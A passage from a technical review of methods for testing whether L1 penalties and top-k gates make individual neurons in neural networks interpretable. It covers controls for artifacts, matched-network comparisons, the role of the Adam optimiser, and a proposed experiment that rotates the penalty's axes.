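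The same doubt applies to neurons under a top-k gate. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov and colleagues found much higher explanation scores with the gate than without it, but both models were trained. Scoring an untrained top-k model would show how much of that difference the gate produces without training.

### Selectivity before and after training

Vision researchers have disagreed about whether untrained networks contain selective neurons. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports that untrained networks contain units selective for faces and for 39 of 1,000 other image classes. These units responded differently to scrambled images of the objects, which suggested that the units were sensitive to whole objects.

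*Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* (Dipani and Ratan Murty, 2026) applied a stricter test, looking for units that respond more to faces, bodies or scenes than to every other category and then checking those units on a separate set of images. Selective units appeared reliably in 36 trained networks. None of the 20 untrained networks (four architectures with five random starts each) met the criterion at t > 7, where t is the difference in response divided by its standard error. At t > 3 some units passed, but their preference did not consistently carry over to new images.

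Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, found the same in an untrained ResNet-50. Its candidate face and scene units lost their selectivity on two other image sets. Candidates from the early layers of trained networks also lost their selectivity, while candidates from the final layer kept it.

Together, the two 2026 studies make a good case that training produces robust selectivity for these categories. They also explain how an untrained network can appear selective. Some units pass a lenient threshold by chance, and others respond to brightness or contours that happen to differ between the categories in one image set. Testing on new images from the same set would reveal which units passed by chance, but detecting those that respond to brightness or contours requires a set with different backgrounds and lighting.

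### Dead neurons and shrunken activations

A sparsity mechanism can leave some neurons permanently inactive. In the *Sparse Transformer* models, Korznikov and colleagues counted a neuron as dead if it fired on fewer than one in a million tokens. With 8 active neurons per layer, 3.5% of neurons were dead in a layer of 8,192 and 22.9% in a layer of 16,384, even though the researchers gave nearly inactive neurons new random weights every 1,000 training steps.

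Dead neurons raise across-neuron kurtosis by adding zeros. If half the neurons in a ReLU layer die and the rest carry Gaussian noise, the kurtosis doubles from 5.4 to 11. Nearly dead neurons distort across-input kurtosis even more. A neuron that fires once in 10,000 inputs has a kurtosis of 9,998, which is enough to raise the average over 512 neurons by almost 20, so the median is much safer to use than the mean.

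Leaving dead neurons out of the count can raise the share of interpretable neurons without making any neuron more interpretable. If 60 of 100 neurons are interpretable and a penalty kills 20 of the other 40, the share among live neurons rises to 75%. A study should report the share of dead neurons and give results both with and without them.

An L1 penalty also shrinks the activations that survive. In the simplest case, a neuron that would ideally have the value z pays a cost of λ per unit of activation, and training chooses the a ≥ 0 that minimises

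(a − z)²/2 + λa

With an L1 penalty, the solution is a = max(0, z − λ). Values below λ become zero and every other value falls by λ. With Gaussian noise and λ = 1.28, the same 10% of values stay nonzero as under the hard gate above, but the kurtosis is about 39 instead of 11. Subtracting λ leaves the values just above the threshold close to zero, so the largest values stand out more. An L1 network can therefore have much heavier tails than a top-k network with the same number of active neurons, even when its features are no better aligned with neurons.

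Shrinkage also inflates scores for single neurons. Without shrinkage, a neuron that responds at 1.0 to one feature and 0.5 to another has an r of 0.67. If λ = 0.3, the responses fall to 0.7 and 0.2, and r rises to 0.78. In this simple model, adding λ back to every active neuron undoes the shrinkage, and the kurtosis of the noise returns to 11. This correction can't recover a second response that fell to zero, so the responses before the gate are worth checking too.

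### Choosing the best of many

Searching for the neurons that best match a label introduces the same upward bias as in the matching scores described earlier. With 10,000 neurons and a 1% significance threshold, about 100 will pass by chance.

Repeating the whole search on shuffled labels shows how large a difference can arise by chance. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) looked for the autoencoder unit whose average activation differed most between two groups of texts, and the largest difference was 31.55. The study then shuffled the labels at random 200 times and took the largest difference over all units each time. These maxima averaged 1.43, and none came near 31.55. The comparison is fair because the real and shuffled values were both selected as the largest in the same search. The study used raw differences because dividing each difference by its standard deviation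 made the shuffled results look stronger than the real ones.

Researchers can also search over explanations. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied single weights in models trained to keep most weights at zero. This mechanism differs from activation sparsity. For each nonzero weight, they had a language model propose 100 rules for when the weight matters, and they kept the best one. A weight passed if its best rule accounted for at least 75% of the effect of removing the weight, without covering most of the text.

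| Model | Same text | New text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70M | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models share an architecture. On the text used to choose the rules, the sparse one had 1.6 times as many interpretable weights as the dense one, and under the strictest test it had 6.4 times as many. Selection had therefore made the advantage of sparsity look much smaller. But the 6.4 ratio may be too high, because few weights in the dense models have effects large enough to measure reliably, and a noisy measurement fails the strictest test whatever the weight does. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim excluded weights that are exactly zero from these rates, for much the same reason that dead neurons need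 separate treatment.

A wider layer has more candidate units, which by itself improves the best match. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, matched autoencoder units to labelled image attributes and subtracted the score that the same search produces on an untrained autoencoder of the same size. They also made pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a plain or a striped belly, and checked whether the matched units switched on or off accordingly. Larger autoencoders had better matches but tended to respond less accurately to these changes. Of the measures they evaluated, only their matching score and this image-pair test reliably separated trained from untrained autoencoders.

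| Artifact | Symptom | Control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zeros from a gate | High kurtosis and a privilege gap, even for noise | Matched noise through the same gate; activations before the gate |
| Inputs with different norms | High across-input kurtosis in every basis | Random rotations; vectors scaled to length 1 |
| Neurons with different variances | A privilege gap without rare features | Equal variances; matched noise |
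| Structure in the data or initial weights | Good scores in an untrained network | Same architecture untrained, with weights of matched scale |
| Dead or nearly dead neurons | A few enormous kurtosis values; better averages among survivors | Medians; share of dead neurons; scores with and without them |
| Shrinkage under L1 | Heavier tails than a hard gate with equally many active neurons | Shrinkage added back; responses before the gate |
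| Best of many neurons or labels | Matches that weaken on new inputs | Whole search repeated on shuffled labels; new inputs |
| A flattering analysis method | High scores for random matrices | The same method applied to random matrices |

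## Showing that the sparsity mechanism caused the alignment

These controls separate learned alignment from artifacts, but they don't isolate the effect of the L1 penalty or top-k gate. A network can also learn aligned features because of its activation function, its optimiser or the width of its layers. To show that the sparsity mechanism contributed, researchers have to compare the network with one trained without the mechanism but otherwise as similar as possible.

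### The difference between matched networks

Let G(s) be the privilege gap of a network trained with the mechanism at strength s, where s = 0 means no mechanism. The mechanism's effect is

Δ(s) = G(s) − G(0)

A score for single neurons can replace G. Subtracting G(0) is necessary because it is rarely zero. De Varda and colleagues, for example, found small positive gaps in language models trained without a sparsity penalty.

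A gate complicates the subtraction, because its zeros produce a gap even in noise. One remedy is to compute Δ for untrained copies of both networks and subtract that as well. With kurtosis, however, this correction could turn perfect alignment into a negative effect. In the layer of 512 neurons with 8 active, perfectly separated features gave a gap of 59, while noise gave 63. It is safer to measure before the gate or to use neuron scores.

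The experiment needs several random seeds because all the neurons in one network depend on the same initialization and data order, so even thousands of them can't show whether a second run would give the same result. The best design is to train both networks from each seed and compute Δ separately for each seed. If Δ is positive for every seed, a two-sided sign test gives p = 0.06 with five seeds and p = 0.03 with six.

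Measuring Δ at several sparsity strengths provides another kind of evidence. If the mechanism causes the alignment, Δ should grow as the penalty rises or k falls, at least until neurons start to die. A learning rate that happens to suit one of the two networks could produce a difference at one strength, but it would rarely make Δ increase steadily across several.

| Matched quantity | Rival explanation removed | What usually still differs |
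| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss | The weaker model has simpler features, which are easier to describe | Width or length of training |
| Width | More neurons leave more room for one feature each | Loss |
| Training data | The features differ in content or rarity | Loss or width |

A gate usually reduces performance, so an ungated network trained in the same way can't match a gated one on both loss and width. Two separate controls, one matched to the gated network on loss and the other on width, are better than a single control that matches both because its training was stopped early. De Varda and colleagues found that most of the privilege gap appears late in training, so a control stopped early could have an artificially small gap.

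### Thirty-five models with and without a gate

Korznikov and colleagues used both controls. They trained 35 five-layer language models on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. They trained one model for each combination of seven widths, from 256 to 16,384 neurons per layer, and five gate settings (k = 8, 16, 32 or 64, or no gate). Each model was trained on about 4.9 billion tokens in the same order.

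They then applied the automated explanation procedure to 100 random neurons from each of four models, with 20 new texts per neuron.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No gate, smallest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51 to 0.61 |
| No gate, matched on loss | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| No gate, matched on width | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61 to 0.72 |
| Top-k gate, k = 8 | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82 to 0.91 |

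The gate's advantage is 0.20 at equal width and 0.26 at equal loss. Judging from the intervals in the table, each difference is uncertain by about 0.07 either way, so neither is due to chance in which neurons they sampled. Width also seems to help by itself, since the ungated models' score rises by 0.10 from the narrowest to the widest. The advantage at equal loss therefore includes some benefit from width, and 0.20 is the better estimate of what the gate adds.

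Korznikov and colleagues describe the advantage at equal loss as a 43% improvement. That percentage is based on the raw scores, but a useless description already scores 0.5. The gated model's score is 3.5 times as far above 0.5 as the ungated model's.

At equal width, the ungated model is the better language model, and better models might have subtler features that are harder to describe. The size of this difference follows from a formula that Korznikov and colleagues fitted to the losses of all 35 models:

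loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × k^(−0.015)

M is the number of neurons divided by 256. If k equals the full width when there is no gate, the formula gives a loss of about 1.44 for the gated model and 1.30 for the ungated model of the same width. But among the ungated models, the score rises as the loss falls, which is the opposite of what this rival explanation predicts.

The comparison is good evidence that the gated set-up makes neurons easier to describe in this model. It is weaker evidence about the gate alone, because the set-up also includes resampling, which gives nearly inactive neurons new random weights. Ungated neurons are seldom that inactive, so resampling mostly affects the gated models. It could raise their score by giving a failed neuron many chances to learn a useful feature. Training the gated model without resampling would test this, as the LayerNorm-only control did for SoLU.

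All 35 models also use the same random seed. This makes the comparison fairer because gated and ungated models of equal width can start from the same weights. However, the confidence intervals only account for the choice of neurons, not for how much the score varies between training runs.

The four scores also don't show how the effect depends on the sparsity mechanism's strength, because only one of the four models has a gate. Scoring the other gated models could show this. According to the formula, the models with k = 16 at the same width and k = 32 or 64 at half the width all have losses between 1.42 and 1.45. Together with the gated model above and the ungated one with 1,024 neurons, they would form a series of increasing sparsity at nearly constant loss. Korznikov and colleagues have released all the models, so anyone could score this series without training new ones.

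The training data limit how far the result generalises. Children's stories are full of stock phrases, and many of the gated neurons respond to them. One fires on the word "lesson" in sentences like "They learned a lesson that day", and another on "made sure" after "From that day on". Both kinds of model were trained on the same stories, so the stories can't explain the difference between them. But a gate might help less on text with more varied and abstract content.

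The paper also doesn't compare the neurons with rotated axes. A useful control would rotate the values before the ReLU, apply the ReLU and the same top-k rule, and then describe the resulting units, which would be as sparse as the real neurons but lie along random axes. Rotating the activations after the gate would tell us little because it would destroy the zeros. If the control units also scored 0.8, the score would mostly reflect sparsity. A score of 0.6 would suggest that the particular axes matter a great deal.

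### A gate on the hidden state

Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, put the gate on each layer's output instead of inside the MLP. Their models keep 64 of 1,024 or 2,048 values in every layer except the last two, which have no gate. They phased the gate in over the first 20% of steps to help training converge.

They measured how widely each neuron's activity spreads over the vocabulary, using token entropy. If p_d is the share of a neuron's average activation that falls on token d, then

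H = −Σ p_d log p_d

A neuron that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0. In a 24-layer model without the gate, the entropy was about 9.4 in the first layers, dropped sharply, and rose again to between 8 and 9 near the output. In the gated layers, it stayed between 6 and 7.

The comparison does not control for loss. At a width of 1,024, the gate raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 11.76 to 14.96. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 56% to 31%, which is close to chance. However, the wider gated model reached a perplexity of 11.63, about the same as the narrower ungated model, and its entropy was lower still. Comparing those two models directly would remove most of the difference in loss.

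Low token entropy is also ambiguous, because Heap and colleagues found that even autoencoder units trained on random transformers tend to fire on one or a few tokens. A gate could therefore lower the entropy by selecting neurons that respond to single words, without aligning more abstract features with neurons.

The last two layers have no gate but share a seed, data and loss with the gated layers, which makes them a useful comparison within one network. Their entropy is much higher. Position could explain some of this difference, since entropy also rises towards the output in the ungated model. Removing the gate from two middle layers would separate the effect of the gate from that of position.

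### Ordinary neurons are already sparse

The network without the mechanism may already have fairly well-aligned neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) searches ordinary Llama and Gemma models for circuits, which are small sets of units that account for a particular behaviour. One task is to choose between "have" and "has" after "The secretaries near the cars".

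1. Estimate how much each unit contributes to the model's preference for the correct verb.
2. Keep the units with the largest contributions and set all others to their average activations.
3. Check how much of the preference remains.
4. Do the reverse, setting only the selected units to their averages, and check how much of the preference disappears.

In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 MLP neurons accounted for nearly all of the preference by both tests. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder units were no smaller. When Arora and colleagues used the MLP's outputs instead of its neurons, the circuits had to be about 100 times larger. They suggest that neurons allow smaller circuits because the activation function acts on each one separately, while nothing similar acts on the individual outputs.

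The result depends partly on the method used to estimate contributions. With integrated gradients, an older and noisier method, the neurons still looked somewhat less sparse than the autoencoder units. The difference disappeared with RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations when computing gradients.

Arora and colleagues tested a chat version of Llama on 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Rescaling a single neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

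Any sparsity mechanism therefore has to be compared with an ordinary model, whose circuits may already be as small. Korznikov and colleagues found circuits with a median of 12 neurons in their gated model, for predictions such as "eat" after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". They report no circuits for the ungated models, so these results don't show what the gate contributed. Their figure of 12 also can't be compared with Arora and colleagues' 200, because the two studies use different models, tasks and success criteria, and Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two positions in a sentence as two units.

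Their own result also needs a rotated control. Comparing MLP neurons with MLP outputs changes more than the axes, because the two differ in number and content. One could rotate the neuron activations, set the less important rotated coordinates to their averages, and rotate back before applying the next matrix. If the circuits became much larger, the neuron axes would be the reason the original circuits are small. Even then, a small circuit would show only that few neurons matter for a behaviour, because each one could still have several other meanings.

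### Adam as a rival cause

The optimiser can favour the neuron axes even when nothing in the architecture does. Adam divides each weight's average gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size, so its first step moves every weight by the same amount η, regardless of its gradient's size. If two weights have gradients of 0.8 and 0.6, Adam changes both by η. If we rotate the axes so that the whole gradient lies along the first one, Adam changes only that coordinate, again by η. The first update is 41% longer than the second and points 8 degrees away from it, although only the axes have changed. Gradient descent would make the same update in either set of axes.

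Singh confirmed that this matters in practice. Two transformers that were identical up to a rotation began to diverge at the first step of training with Adam.

The experiments mentioned earlier, in which excess kurtosis was above 100 with Adam and near 0 with gradient descent with momentum, are a good example of a matched comparison. Researchers trained the same 12-million-parameter language model on TinyStories with each optimiser. Gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so the models matched on loss, width and data but not on training length. The extra training is unlikely to explain the result, because kurtosis rose during training with Adam but not with gradient descent.

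*From Attention to Activation* compared more optimisers, using a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters. The table gives raw kurtosis, not excess kurtosis.

| Optimiser | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adam | 140 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (Adam without averaged gradients) | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| Gradient descent with momentum, 8 times as many steps | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| Gradient descent without momentum, 8 times as many steps | 3.2 | 33.4 |
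| Adam in randomly rotated axes | 3.0 | 26.8 |

The first and last rows make the best comparison because they have equal training length and nearly equal perplexity. They differ only in the axes in which Adam computes its updates.

Evidence also points to a graded effect. Adam adds a small constant ε to the number it divides by. As ε grows, the division matters less and Adam behaves more like gradient descent with momentum. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) found that a larger ε reduces outliers in transformers with 130 million parameters.

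Adam is only one cause. All five models in the table use a normalisation step with a single learned scale and a modified softmax that lets attention heads attend to nothing. With rotated Adam but the ordinary softmax, kurtosis was 323. With the modified softmax and a separate learned scale for each coordinate, it was 381, and with LayerNorm it was 188.

A longer training run shows how two causes can depend on each other. On the first token of a text, kurtosis was 515 with ordinary Adam and the ordinary softmax. Rotating Adam alone lowered it to 446, changing the softmax alone lowered it to 175, and making both changes lowered it to 10.

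An L1 penalty could interact with Adam in the same way. If both the penalised and the unpenalised network use Adam, the subtraction removes the alignment that Adam produces alone, but not any extra alignment that Adam and the penalty produce only together. One could test for this by retraining both networks with an optimiser that treats all axes alike and checking whether Δ changes.

Changing the optimiser's axes can itself affect the loss. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) trained GPT-2 with Adam in rotated axes and found significantly worse performance. Perplexity in the table is nearly unchanged, probably because those rotations stayed within each weight matrix, while the 2024 study mixed weights from all over the network. Rotating within each matrix is therefore safer, but the loss still needs checking. Muon, a newer optimiser that passes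 Singh's test for treating all rotations alike, may be another option.

### Sparsely gated linear neurons

In most networks with a top-k gate, an activation function also acts on each neuron, so the gate is not the only part of the layer that privileges the neuron axes. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, removed the activation function. For an input z, the layer computes

output = Σ gᵢ uᵢ (vᵢ · z)

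where vᵢ holds neuron i's input weights and uᵢ its output weights. A separate gating network sets all but k = 8 of the gating weights gᵢ to zero. Once it has chosen the eight neurons and their weights, the rest of the layer is linear.

Networks can also be matched on compute, as Schug did when comparing this layer with standard ones. The layer achieved competitive perplexity at all four compute budgets, and adding a ReLU to its neurons raised perplexity from 18.2 to 21.1. A transformer can therefore do without an activation function in these layers, so researchers can study the effect of a gate without one.

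The study provides less evidence about whether single neurons have single meanings. In a small model trained on TinyStories, Schug compared the sets of neurons that the gate selects for different tokens. The sets for different names were similar, as were those for different punctuation marks, and the sets for names were close to those for pronouns. Replacing one prompt's gating weights with another's also moved the model's prediction part of the way towards its prediction for the other prompt. But Schug did not score single neurons or compare the layer with an ungated one.

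The gate's design could also produce some of this structure. To choose quickly among many neurons, the gating network computes two short lists of scores, and each neuron's score combines one entry from each list. Neurons that share an entry will tend to be active together even if their weights are unrelated. An untrained copy of the layer would show how much of the grouping arises this way.

Schug also cites Herbst and colleagues, who found that neurons in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many small subnetworks, become less polysemantic as fewer subnetworks are active.

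### A proposed test: turning the penalty's axes

A stronger test would apply the sparsity mechanism along axes other than the neurons' own and check whether the features align with those axes instead. No published study seems to have done this with an L1 penalty or a top-k gate. The closest work is Bird's, which used autoencoders with tanh applied along new directions.

Take a layer with activation vector h and no activation function, and draw a random rotation R before training. R stays fixed throughout. The ordinary L1 penalty λ Σ|hᵢ| becomes

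λ Σ |(Rh)ᵢ|

The penalty is now lowest when each feature lies on one of R's axes. For a top-k gate, one would replace h with Rᵀ TopK(Rh), where TopK keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values.

After training, one compares the kurtosis along R's axes with the kurtosis along the axes of, say, 99 other random rotations. All of these values come from the same network, so the loss, width, data and seed are the same. Only the penalty makes R different from the other rotations. If the penalty had no effect on the features' orientation, R would have a 1% chance of ranking first among the 100.

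In the two-neuron example with the penalty turned by 30 degrees, the possible outcomes are easy to tell apart.

| Where the features lie | Average L1 cost | Excess kurtosis along the penalty's axes | Excess kurtosis along the neuron axes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On the penalty's axes | 0.100 | 15.05 | 9.4 |
| Halfway between | 0.121 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| On the neuron axes | 0.134 | 9.4 | 15.05 |

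With plain gradient descent, we can predict the result without running the experiment. Let h = W₁x and let the output be W₂h. Replacing W₁ with U₁ = RW₁ and W₂ with U₂ = W₂Rᵀ leaves the network's function unchanged, as shown earlier, and the turned penalty on W₁x is the ordinary penalty on U₁x. Gradient descent makes equivalent updates to either pair of weights, and Gaussian starting weights have the same distribution in both. Training with the turned penalty is therefore ordinary training described in different axes, and the features will align with R as well as they normally align with the neurons. If they don't, the code has an error or some other part of the set-up depends on the neuron axes.

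The experiment becomes informative when Adam is combined with the penalty, because Adam still computes its updates along the neuron axes while the penalty acts along R's axes. With a weak penalty, the features might stay near the neuron axes or settle in between. With a stronger one, they should move towards R's axes. Measuring kurtosis along both sets of axes for several values of λ would show how strong the penalty has to be to outweigh Adam.

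A ReLU would interfere more severely, because it makes every activation nonnegative. An axis of a random rotation has positive and negative entries in about equal numbers, so in a wide layer no activation vector can lie on it. The closest possible vector keeps the axis's positive entries and sets the rest to zero. It retains half of the squared length, so its cosine with the axis is √0.5, or about 0.71. Even a very strong penalty could therefore bring a feature only to within about 45 degrees of the axis. If features in a ReLU layer did not align with the rotated axes, this would not show that the penalty has no effect.

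One could separate the effects of the ReLU and the penalty by rotating their axes independently. With both on the neuron axes, the network is an ordinary one. Rotating only the penalty's axes shows how far the penalty can pull the features away from the ReLU's axes, and rotating only the ReLU's axes shows how far the ReLU can pull them away from the penalty's. If both sets of axes rotate together and the optimiser treats all axes alike, the features should rotate fully with them.

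The L1 version is easier to interpret than the top-k version. A turned top-k gate sets most coordinates along R's axes to zero even in an untrained network, so one would have to measure before the gate. An L1 penalty acts only through training, so a peak along R's axes has to be learned. Unusually low values are also worth looking for, because when Bird used activation functions with their directions arranged as a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent), the activations consistently clustered away from those directions.
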